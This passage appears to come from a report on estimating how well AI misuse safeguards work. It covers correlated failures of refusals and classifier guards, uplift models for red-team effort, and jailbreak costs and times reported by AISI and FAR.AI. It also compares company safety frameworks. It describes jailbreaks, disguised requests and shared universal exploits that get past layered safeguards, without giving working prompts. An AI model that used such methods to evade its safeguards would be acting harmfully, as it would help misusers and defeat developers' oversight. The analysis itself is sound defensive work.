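| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.028 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The result depends on which barrier the analyst starts from. Starting from the refusal and applying high dependence to the guard gives 0.0525, slightly more than the guard's total failure probability. Starting from the stronger barrier avoids this.

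The formulas also cap the credit for a second barrier. At low dependence, a checker who never makes a mistake when working alone still fails one time in 20 after a colleague's error. That rate rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. So if a model refused 99.9% of harmful requests in a test, an analyst who judged its dependence on the guard to be moderate could credit it with reducing the risk by at most a factor of seven.

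Analysts choose a level of dependence by asking whether the same people do both tasks, how close together in time and place the tasks are, and whether the second person has any new information. Analysts can ask similar questions about AI safeguards, such as whether the developer built the guard from the same base model as the model it protects, and whether the guard reads only the same text as that model or also sees the account's history. Darapaneni and colleagues expect the same inputs to fool both a main model and a judge model from the same family, which would suggest at least moderate dependence.

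Swain and Guttmann based their dependence levels largely on expert judgement, and their numbers describe control-room staff. An AI developer who borrowed them would be guessing at the size of the effect, but would have to choose a level and defend it. Someone who multiplies two failure rates instead has assumed zero dependence, perhaps without noticing.

### The three barriers together

We now add the deterministic control, which has a failure probability of 0.01, and assume that it fails independently of the other two. With 1,000 harmful attempts a year, the results are:

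| Assumption about the refusal and the guard | Both fail | Successful attempts a year, with the deterministic control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Beta factor of 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| High dependence on the human reliability scale | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| Fully coupled | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| No credit for either | 1 | 10 |

Depending on the correction, the estimate ranges from one successful attempt every twenty years to one every two years. Even in the fully coupled case, the success rate is a twentieth of what it would be with no credit for either learned safeguard. Dependence between the refusal and the guard doesn't justify giving both zero credit, because the guard still stops 95% of attempts however closely their failures coincide. A case for zero credit has to dispute the 95% figure, for example by arguing that the test did not resemble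 real attacks or that some routes to the model have no guard.

The most important assumption in the table is that the deterministic control fails independently of the two learned safeguards. In the row with a correlation of 0.5, the learned safeguards fail together with probability 0.038. If that joint failure has a correlation of just 0.1 with failures of the control, the expected number of successes rises from 0.38 to about 2.3 a year. This could happen even if the weaknesses themselves are unrelated, if the people skilled enough to fool both safeguards had also studied the control and found a gap in it.

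### Bounds and corrections in work on AI agents

Two recent papers on AI safeguards do more than multiply probabilities. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use bounds in an example about a care-home robot directed by a language model. One layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, another checks that the robot may operate in current conditions, and the last keeps its movements safe. The paper assigns these layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, illustrative figures loosely based on published results for similar components.

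Multiplying the three success rates gives a 0.787 chance that the robot operates safely. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be as low as 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77. A developer could calculate this lower figure from the separate success rates alone, before collecting any data on joint failures.

In the robot example, the layers do different jobs, and all of them have to work for the robot to be safe. In the running example, a refusal and a classifier guard do much the same job, and either can stop an attempt. If the robot's layers tend to fail together, their failures fall on fewer occasions and the robot is safe more often, whereas a guard that tends to fail with the refusal is less likely to stop the attempts the refusal misses. Not knowing the dependence also matters much more for backups. It lowers the robot's safety figure by less than two percentage points,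 but for the refusal and the guard, the worst-case joint failure rate is ten times the product of their separate rates.

Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, in which each layer's success probability is conditional on the success of the layers before it. In their example, the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, which raises the second and third probabilities to 0.94 and 0.96 and the overall chance of safety to 0.857. They wrongly present one of their intermediate formulas, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, as a lower bound. It gives 0.830, but their exact calculation from the same rates gives 0.826, so the formula is an upper bound and a safety case that used it would overstate safety.

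The conditional values are hard to estimate. Each step in an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual confidence intervals, which assume independent samples, don't apply.

*CivicShield* is closer to the running example because it deals with backup layers. It considers an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation and has to get past four layers. The attack's assumed chances of doing so are 30% for a filter on meaning, 15% for a monitor that tracks the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector and 5% for a human reviewer. Multiplying these gives a success rate of 0.045%. The paper then blends this figure with the failure rate of a single layer, giving the single layer more weight as the assumed correlation rises. It reports success rates of 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% for correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

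These figures show how far an optimistic assumption can understate the failure rate, but they are not reliable estimates. The paper's formula gives 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3% for the same correlations, not the numbers in its table. The 8.2% figure is also impossible if the human reviewer misses only 5% of these attacks, because all four layers can't fail together more often than the best one fails. The formula allows this because its result approaches the weakest layer's failure rate, 30%, as correlation rises. The true ceiling is the strongest layer's rate, 5%, and using it would give about 1.2% at a correlation of 0.7.

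*CivicShield* acknowledges that nobody measured the correlations. It proposes a beta factor of at most 0.15, based on the share of its listed attack types that would work against any detection method a layer might use. This is a reasonable start, but attack types that make up 15% of a list may account for most of the attacks people carry out, particularly if they work.

### An attacker's choices are not random events

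Every formula so far treats the mix of attempts as fixed, but attackers can change the mix once they learn which attempts succeed. Suppose the developer's test contained two kinds of attempt, and within each kind the refusal and the guard fail independently.

| Kind of attempt | Share of the test | Refusal fails | Guard misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
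| Disguised | 10% | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Average over the test | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.023 |

The averages match the running example. The joint failure probability is 0.023, nearly five times the product of the two safeguards' separate failure rates, even though they share no faulty part. They fail together because disguised attempts are hard for both. An analyst could correctly measure this correlation as about 0.28 and put it into the formula.

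If every attacker then switches to disguised attempts, the joint failure probability rises to 0.23, more than four times the supposed upper limit of 0.05. The limit is mathematically sound, but it applies only to the mix of attempts on which the developer measured the two rates. Assuming worst-case dependence therefore does not protect against a change in what people try. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the difference between kinds of attempt can be even larger in practice.

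Risk analysts argued about this problem at length after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a large assessment of bioterrorism risk that used event trees. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use, much as they would for equipment failures. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the work in 2008, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. It advised the department to correct the assessment's flaws before basing decisions on it, and to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose whatever best serves their goals.

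Louis Anthony Cox made a related argument the same year, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. Threat here means the probability of an attack, and vulnerability means the probability that it succeeds. Cox objected that multiplying separate estimates of the factors ignores the correlation between them, which arises because attackers prefer targets that are weak and valuable. The formula's scores may also be a poor guide to where a defender should spend money.

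A hypothetical case shows how that can happen. An AI product can be attacked through a chat window or a file upload. The chat window receives 950 harmful attempts a year, of which 1% succeed, or 9.5. The upload receives 50, of which 10% succeed, or 5. The developer can halve the failure probability on only one route, and these figures favour the chat window, where doing so would prevent about five successes a year instead of two or three. But suppose attackers notice that the upload is easier and make all 1,000 attempts there. There will then be 100 successes a year if the developer has strengthened the chat window, compared with 50 if it has strengthened the upload.

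In 2011 Gerald Brown and Cox went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argued that a defender's probabilities can mislead even when the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated, because the attacker may have different information. In the AI case, an expert might reasonably say that a new disguise for a harmful request has a 10% chance of working. An attacker who has tested it privately knows whether it works, and will use it only if it does. The 10% is then a fair summary of what the expert knows but a poor forecast of how often the attacks people launch will succeed.

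### Replies to the objection

One reply is to calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input. In a game-theoretic model, the analyst specifies each side's options and what each side wants. The attacker picks the best option against the defences in place, and the defender chooses defences with that response in mind. In the two-route example, such a model would lead the developer to strengthen the upload. The refusal would still have a failure probability, but a separate one for each method the attacker might choose.

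The weakness of these models is that whoever builds one has to know what attackers want and how much they know. A model in which every attacker finds the best method straight away will overstate the danger from someone who types one request and gives up. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks offered a compromise in their 2009 paper *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The defender models the attacker's decision but, being unsure of the attacker's goals and beliefs, puts probabilities on them. This gives a probability for each choice the attacker could make, which the defender can use in an ordinary risk calculation. Those probabilities still come from judgement, but they change when the defences change, unlike the fixed probabilities in an event tree.

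In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a role for the older methods. They expected no single method to be enough for a new field and saw room for event trees alongside decision analysis and game theory. Ordinary statistics are also worth keeping for AI misuse because the developer of a popular model can observe a very large number of harmful requests, whereas terrorist attacks are rare and leave analysts few cases to learn from. If most of these requests are plain and stay plain from month to month, a measured failure rate will predict the outcome for the plain ones quite well. But the most serious harm probably comes from a small number of people who behave differently from the rest.

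Another reply is to give conditional estimates. The analyst doesn't forecast how many attackers of each kind there will be, and reports only how likely each kind is to succeed. Using the table of plain and disguised attempts, and a deterministic control that fails with probability 0.01, a safety case could report:

- **Someone who makes a plain request:** 0.0005 × 0.01, or 5 in a million.
- **Someone who disguises the request:** 0.23 × 0.01, or about 2 in a thousand.
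- **Someone who disguises the request and knows a gap in the deterministic control:** 0.23 × 1, or nearly one in four.

These figures stay valid if attackers move between groups, as long as nobody invents a better disguise. They also show much more clearly what the refusal contributes. It stops 95% of plain requests but fewer than half of disguised ones.

To show that expected harm stays below a threshold, as Clymer and colleagues propose, a developer needs to combine the conditional estimates with the number of people in each group. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attempts are plain, 99 are disguised, and one comes from a person who also knows the gap. The plain attempts contribute 0.0045 expected successes a year, the disguised ones about 0.22, and the single informed attacker about 0.23. That attacker accounts for about half the risk, so the developer would learn more by finding out how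 many such people there are than by measuring the average refusal rate to another decimal place.

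## Crediting the effort a refusal costs an attacker

Someone whose request a model refuses can reword it and try again until they run out of time or patience. The time it takes to succeed is then more informative than the chance that one attempt succeeds, because many people will give up before they succeed. On this view, a safety case should base the credit it gives a refusal on the time and money needed to get past it.

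UL, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attack. A safe earns the TL-30 rating if testers with a specified set of tools can't open it in 30 minutes of working time. Research on AI attacks has begun to use similar measures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) argues that a success rate ignores the resources an attack uses, so it measures how soon an attacker with a limited budget first succeeds.

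Clymer and colleagues based a safety case for a hypothetical developer on this idea. They consider novice attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who are trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. They count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

### Measuring the effort

The safety case follows the five steps of *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and who might try to defeat them, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Clymer and colleagues explain in detail what evidence a developer could use.

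Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the project, in the proportions a malicious user would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it must justify this, for example by showing that it trained the model to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

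A paid red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword a request, split it up, and take requests in any order. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). A curve for each member shows how many requests that person had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

The curves are useful only if the red team tries hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay skilled contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and pay members of the public only for results. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since they would profit from a release. Members should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. OpenAI went further when AISI tested its biological safeguards, giving the testers unreleased prototypes, model variants without some guardrails, and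 the reasoning of its monitoring models.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time left to test the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer tells members when it would have banned them, instead of actually banning them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate how long it would take using methods that the team can't legally try. Suppose a member takes 25 days to fulfil 100 requests and would have lost five accounts, each of which takes three days to replace. Getting past the safeguards would then take that person 40 days.

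The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. A red-team member with a new jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update, while a real novice could use only about three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### The uplift model

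The curves show how long the safeguards delay people. To convert this delay into harm, Clymer and colleagues compare three situations, marked here with subscripts: no assistant (0), the assistant without safeguards (1), and the assistant with them (2). In slightly simplified notation, their model is:

U = R₂ − R₀

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

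The integrals run from zero to infinity, and the symbols mean:

- U is the uplift, in expected harm per year.
- R₀ and R₂ are the expected harm per year without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- t is the time someone spends on an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of that time across attackers.
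- p₀(t), p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the chances that an attempt of length t succeeds in each of the three situations.
- r is the number of harmful requests someone has made so far, and Q is the number they make per day when nothing gets in the way.
- E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. It is a random variable, because some people are quicker than others.

The last equation connects the red team's work to the risk. A person who makes five requests a day to the unprotected assistant has made 100 after 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days over those 100 requests, the person needs 60 days to make them and has the same chance of success at the end.

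In the second equation, the published paper has p₁ where, by its definitions, it should have p₀. As printed, the equation gives the risk from an unprotected assistant, not the risk in a world without an assistant.

Experts have to estimate a, D, f and p₀, while tests of the model's capabilities inform p₁. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) argues that safety research should measure uplift in people directly. A few such measurements exist. In a study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. The study covers one step of one kind of project, but p₀ and p₁ describe whole projects.

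### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A harmful project takes 90 days without the assistant and 20 days with an unprotected one, and safeguards add 40 days. Anyone who puts in the required time succeeds. The time people will spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share who persist for t days is e^(−t/30). Twenty people start each year. (For simplicity, this includes people who stop within two weeks, whom Clymer and colleagues wouldn't count.)

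| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 0.51 | 10.3 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| Assistant after a universal jailbreak becomes public | 20 | 0.51 | 10.3 |

One success a year would have happened anyway. The safeguarded assistant adds 1.7 a year, and the unprotected assistant adds 9.3. The safeguards therefore remove about four-fifths of the uplift, even though everyone could eventually beat them. The second equation as printed would give an uplift of 2.7 − 10.3, or −7.6, which would imply that releasing the assistant prevented harm.

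The correct equations can also give a negative uplift. If the safeguards added 100 days, the project would take 120 days with the assistant and only 90 without it. But that result depends on people continuing to use the assistant when it slows them down, and in practice they would do without it. A developer should therefore treat the uplift as zero and not claim that its safeguards make the world safer than it was before.

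Some risk models express uplift as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides an attack's chance of success with AI by its chance without. The ratio in the example is 2.7, but it would also be 2.7 if the assistant raised the number of successful attacks from 1 to 2.7 per million years. Comparing risk with a threshold in deaths or money requires the difference between the outcomes with and without AI, which Clymer and colleagues calculate.

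Someone has to decide what the world without the assistant contains. If it contains equally capable rival assistants that are easy to jailbreak, p₀ is already close to p₁. Every developer, including those with weak safeguards, could then argue that its product adds very little.

### How patient and how skilled attackers are

The credit in the example depends as much on the attackers as on the safeguards. In the next table, the project still takes 20 days and the added effort is still 40 days. Only the time attackers are willing to spend changes.

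| Mean time people will spend | Share who persist without safeguards | Share who persist with safeguards | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.14 | 0.002 | 55-fold |
| 30 days | 0.51 | 0.14 | 3.8-fold |
| 90 days | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.6-fold |

No test of the model can show which row is right. Expert surveys can suggest a figure, but there are very few cases of large-scale harm by novices to check it against. The safeguards are also least effective against the most patient people, who may be the most likely to cause serious harm.

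Differences in skill also affect how many attackers succeed. Suppose half of the attackers need only five days to get past the safeguards and the other half need 75. The average is still 40 days, but the share who succeed rises from 0.14 to 0.24, because 43% of the quick half and 4% of the slow half persist long enough. This is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each member of the red team rather than work from the average.

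Clymer and colleagues assume that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices. If so, real attackers will usually take longer than the test suggests, and the estimate is conservative. The assumption is plausible for a novice working alone but less so for everyone with access to a popular product, since a few of those people will be more skilled than anyone the developer hired and may publish what they find. The safety case allows for this by having the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks.

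Expert testers have reported times much shorter than 40 days. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its testers got past the earlier system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though it expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

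In the worked example, the seven hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are about one working day. If that jailbreak kept working for the whole project, the share who persist would fall only from 0.51 to 0.50. A novice would have to be about 45 times slower than the expert for the safeguards to add 40 days. If the developer fixed each jailbreak within a day and the attacker had to spend seven hours finding a new one on each of the 20 days, the safeguards would add 17.5 working days and the share would fall to 0.29. Most of the credit therefore comes from the novice's inexperience, the bans and the repairs, and little comes from the time an expert needs to find one jailbreak.

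Effort can also be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search through combinations of known techniques. The simulated attacker tries each combination on eight requests and, if it works on at least half, tests it on about a hundred. The attacker stops at the first combination that works at least 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly the price per query times the number of combinations times the number of queries per combination. The estimate also corrects for combinations that are near-copies of one another.

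In July 2026, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model yielded a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yielded none in any domain, so the cost for those two was estimated at $14,200 or more. The novices in the safety case have up to $30,000, so they could still afford a jailbreak that cost $14,200.

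These prices apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues present them as a way to compare models. The search also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, so an attacker who uses other methods could pay less than the minimum it found. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as reporting that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none.

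Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool uses up computing power and accounts, so bans and usage limits would matter more and the difficulty of devising an attack would matter less.

### When the delay disappears

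The model treats attempts as independent. This assumption alone doesn't bias the expected total, because attempts that tend to succeed or fail together in a given year can have the same average as independent ones. But the estimate is too low if attackers share their methods. One person may spend 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and post it online, and the next person then needs only a few minutes. E(r) falls almost to zero for everyone, and successes in the worked example rise from 2.7 back to 10.3 a year.

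Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless on a chosen day. Attempts began at random times. People partway through a project when the jailbreak appeared kept their progress and continued at the speed the unprotected assistant allowed. The simulation assumed that the jailbreak attracted no additional attackers.

Because projects still took time to finish, risk didn't pass the developer's threshold until three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer had committed to respond within one month, by restricting access to the assistant if necessary, so it would have acted in time. The simulation's parameters are only examples, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month response as arbitrary. The result shows how a developer could check its response time, but it is not evidence that a month is enough for any real product.

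In the worked example, a one-month deadline for the developer would be too slow, because someone who started on the day the jailbreak became public would finish on day 20, ten days earlier. Faster AI makes it harder for the developer to act in time. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, so projects that once took months may soon take days.

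The developer also has to notice the problem, because in the safety case the month for responding begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If a small group kept a jailbreak to itself for more than two months, the three-month margin would run out before the response was complete. The hypothetical developer tries to prevent this by rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and will buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

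### Delay and response in physical security

People who protect nuclear sites have long given credit for delay, but on stricter terms. *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, divides the protection of a research reactor into detecting intruders, delaying them and responding. One of its principles is that delay should come after detection.

Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cut through a fence, three to force a door and six to open a vault, and guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm when the cutting starts, the intruder still needs 11 minutes, so the guards arrive three minutes before the vault is open. If the only sensor is on the vault, they arrive two minutes too late. The fence and the door still delay the intruder by five minutes, but that delay earns no credit because it comes before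 the alarm.

In an AI product, the alarm might be a member of the public reporting a jailbreak or a classifier flagging an account. The response is a ban, a fix or a restriction on access. If someone works out a method on another model, or in conversations that trigger no flag, that part of the delay happens before the alarm. It still counts in the uplift model, because some people will give up. It deserves no credit against someone who won't give up, and the developer has to rely on the time between detection and success.

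Another of the agency's principles is that delay should be balanced across routes, since an intruder can take the quickest one. AI safeguards are often far from balanced. AISI found that the same model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, gives jailbreak times of about 30 minutes for the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. A developer can therefore credit the measured delay only for the kind of harm and the route into the product that the red team tested.

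Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, combine detection and response in one condition. In their model, the developer first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching for one. An attack isn't worth starting if:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the developer finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, and μ is the rate at which it repairs one that somebody is already exploiting. A working exploit is worth v to the attacker per unit of time. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker c and adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds a weakness.

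Suppose an exploit is worth $10,000 a month, and each $1,000 of effort adds 0.4 discoveries a month. The right-hand side is then 4. If the developer takes a month on average to find a weakness and another month to repair one under attack, m × μ is 1, and the attacker does best by searching hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding the weakness before the developer does. If the developer cuts the repair time to about a week, m × μ reaches 4 and the attacker has no reason to start searching.

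Faster repair lowers the chance of a break-in only by discouraging the attacker. If the attacker searches just as hard as before, a break-in is just as likely but doesn't last as long. The model also assumes that an exploit's value to the attacker builds up over time, which may be true for someone who sells access but not for someone who needs a single dangerous answer and gets it on the first day.

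### Harms that need few requests

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They assume in their model that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. The delay builds up over many requests, and in that time the developer may ban the account or fix the vulnerability. An attacker who needs only two or three answers is delayed much less, which leaves the developer little time to respond. They leave open the problem of harms that unfold too quickly for a developer to react.

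The method also becomes harder to apply when there are many routes to the harm, because no set of requests can represent them all. A developer could instead test a task that is unusually easy or innocent-looking, and argue that people who can't get help with it probably can't get help with the others. In cybersecurity, for example, it might choose malware that closely resembles ordinary software. The developer would still need evidence or expert judgement that the chosen task is among the easiest.

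Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. A developer can choose cautious values for these parameters, though Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. The equations also measure an attacker's effort only in time. The safety case includes reports to the police, which might deter people who have plenty of time, but the equations don't count that effect.

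For the company whose AI agent handles email, one successful message is enough to leak the customer database, and an outsider can spend weeks preparing that message on a copy of the agent without the company knowing. The weeks of work may deter some attackers, but they give the company time to respond only if it can detect the preparation, or if the first few real messages fail and it blocks the sender before one works.

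## Judging the safeguards as a whole: what company frameworks do

AI companies' published safety frameworks describe what a model's safeguards must achieve, and senior staff decide from several kinds of evidence whether the safeguards achieve it. The frameworks don't require anyone to calculate a joint failure probability or an expected number of successful attacks. A measured refusal rate may be part of the evidence, but no rule fixes how much it counts. After release, the company watches for successful attacks and tries to fix the weaknesses they exploit.

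### Why a company might prefer a judgement to a number

To calculate expected harm, a developer needs to know how many people will attempt it, and for the worst harms nobody knows that number. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes such attacks as rare, with limited casualties. Suppose small groups have carried out no catastrophic biological attack in 50 years. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with any rate from zero to about 6% a year. That whole range carries over into the final risk estimate, however carefully the developer has measured the model's refusals.

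Tests of a model's abilities also leave a lot of doubt. Anthropic gave one group of people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with help from a version of Claude Opus 4 that had no safeguards. A control group had only the internet. The first group scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which was about 2.5 times the control group's 25%. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level that called for its stricter protections. With the margin of error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial couldn't show whether the model had reached that level. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway.

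Anthropic says results like these are hard to convert into estimates of real-world risk because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues asked whether a developer could put a number on its confidence in its own argument. They took an argument that a model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks and applied Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong. They found numerical confidence hard to justify, but trying to produce the numbers improved the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as experts who give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise.

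One difficulty, as with barriers, is that errors in an argument's claims may be related. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 60% if the possible errors are independent. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

A judgement can also take account of facts that reduce the risk but don't show up in a failure rate (the share of harmful requests that get through). According to Anthropic, most of the jailbreaks its testers have found seem to make the model's answers worse, and many exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may stop several.

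### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and EU rules, and called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). xAI (2026) replaced its framework on 30 June.

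Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Text | What the developer must show | Attackers it considers |
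|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A strong argument that the model won't make users significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | From individuals with a science degree to teams backed by leading states, depending on what the model can do |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Novices using known biological or chemical threats, and experts developing new ones |
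| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case that a company governance body finds adequate | For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta, February 2025 | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate" before release | From low-skilled to highly skilled actors, depending on the weapon |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risks that are acceptable with a safety margin | Malicious users, including state-backed groups in the case of cyberattacks |
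| EU Code of Practice | Risks that are acceptable with a safety margin, and safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks | Left largely to the developer's own description of each risk |

How much credit a refusal should get depends heavily on the attacker, and Anthropic's policy is the most specific about who that is. For known chemical and biological weapons, it covers individuals and small groups with basic technical training. For new weapons, it covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. For models that could automate AI research, its recommendations for the industry extend to states and to a company's own staff, including the chief executive. A refusal might deserve some credit against people with basic training, but it deserves almost none against employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product.

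None of the six texts sets a failure rate that refusals or classifiers must meet. When the frameworks use numbers, it is mostly to describe what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The EU Code lets developers estimate a risk either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

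Anthropic's promise to keep classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones comes closest to a required rate. It rules out an obvious weakening but doesn't specify which attacks to use in the comparison. Suppose the first guards blocked 95% of the attacks testers then knew about. A later guard could match that figure on the old attacks and still block only 70% of those invented since.

When OpenAI announced the April 2025 text in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction on misuse, but it called the resulting standard "super vague" and objected that OpenAI hadn't made clear what level of assurance would be enough. The same objection applies to "strong argument", "adequate" and "acceptable" in the other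 frameworks.

The standards can also change depending on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because pausing while less careful rivals continued might leave the world less safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. Such clauses may be sensible, but they make it harder to say in advance how good a refusal has to be.

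### Layers without a theory of how they fail

All the companies rely on several layers of protection, but none of the six texts gives a method for estimating how often the layers fail together. xAI promises "redundant layers of safeguards", and OpenAI uses the phrase "defense in depth". ONR's guidance shows that in nuclear engineering, an operator who wants credit for redundancy has to argue that one cause won't defeat both systems.

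Anthropic described its layers in unusual detail in October 2024, in a plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. There were to be four:

1. Controls on who gets access, and with which safeguards.
2. Classifiers that check requests and answers in real time.
3. Slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards.
4. A process for detecting jailbreaks and responding to them quickly.

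Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that got past the ones before it. The model's own refusals are not on the list.

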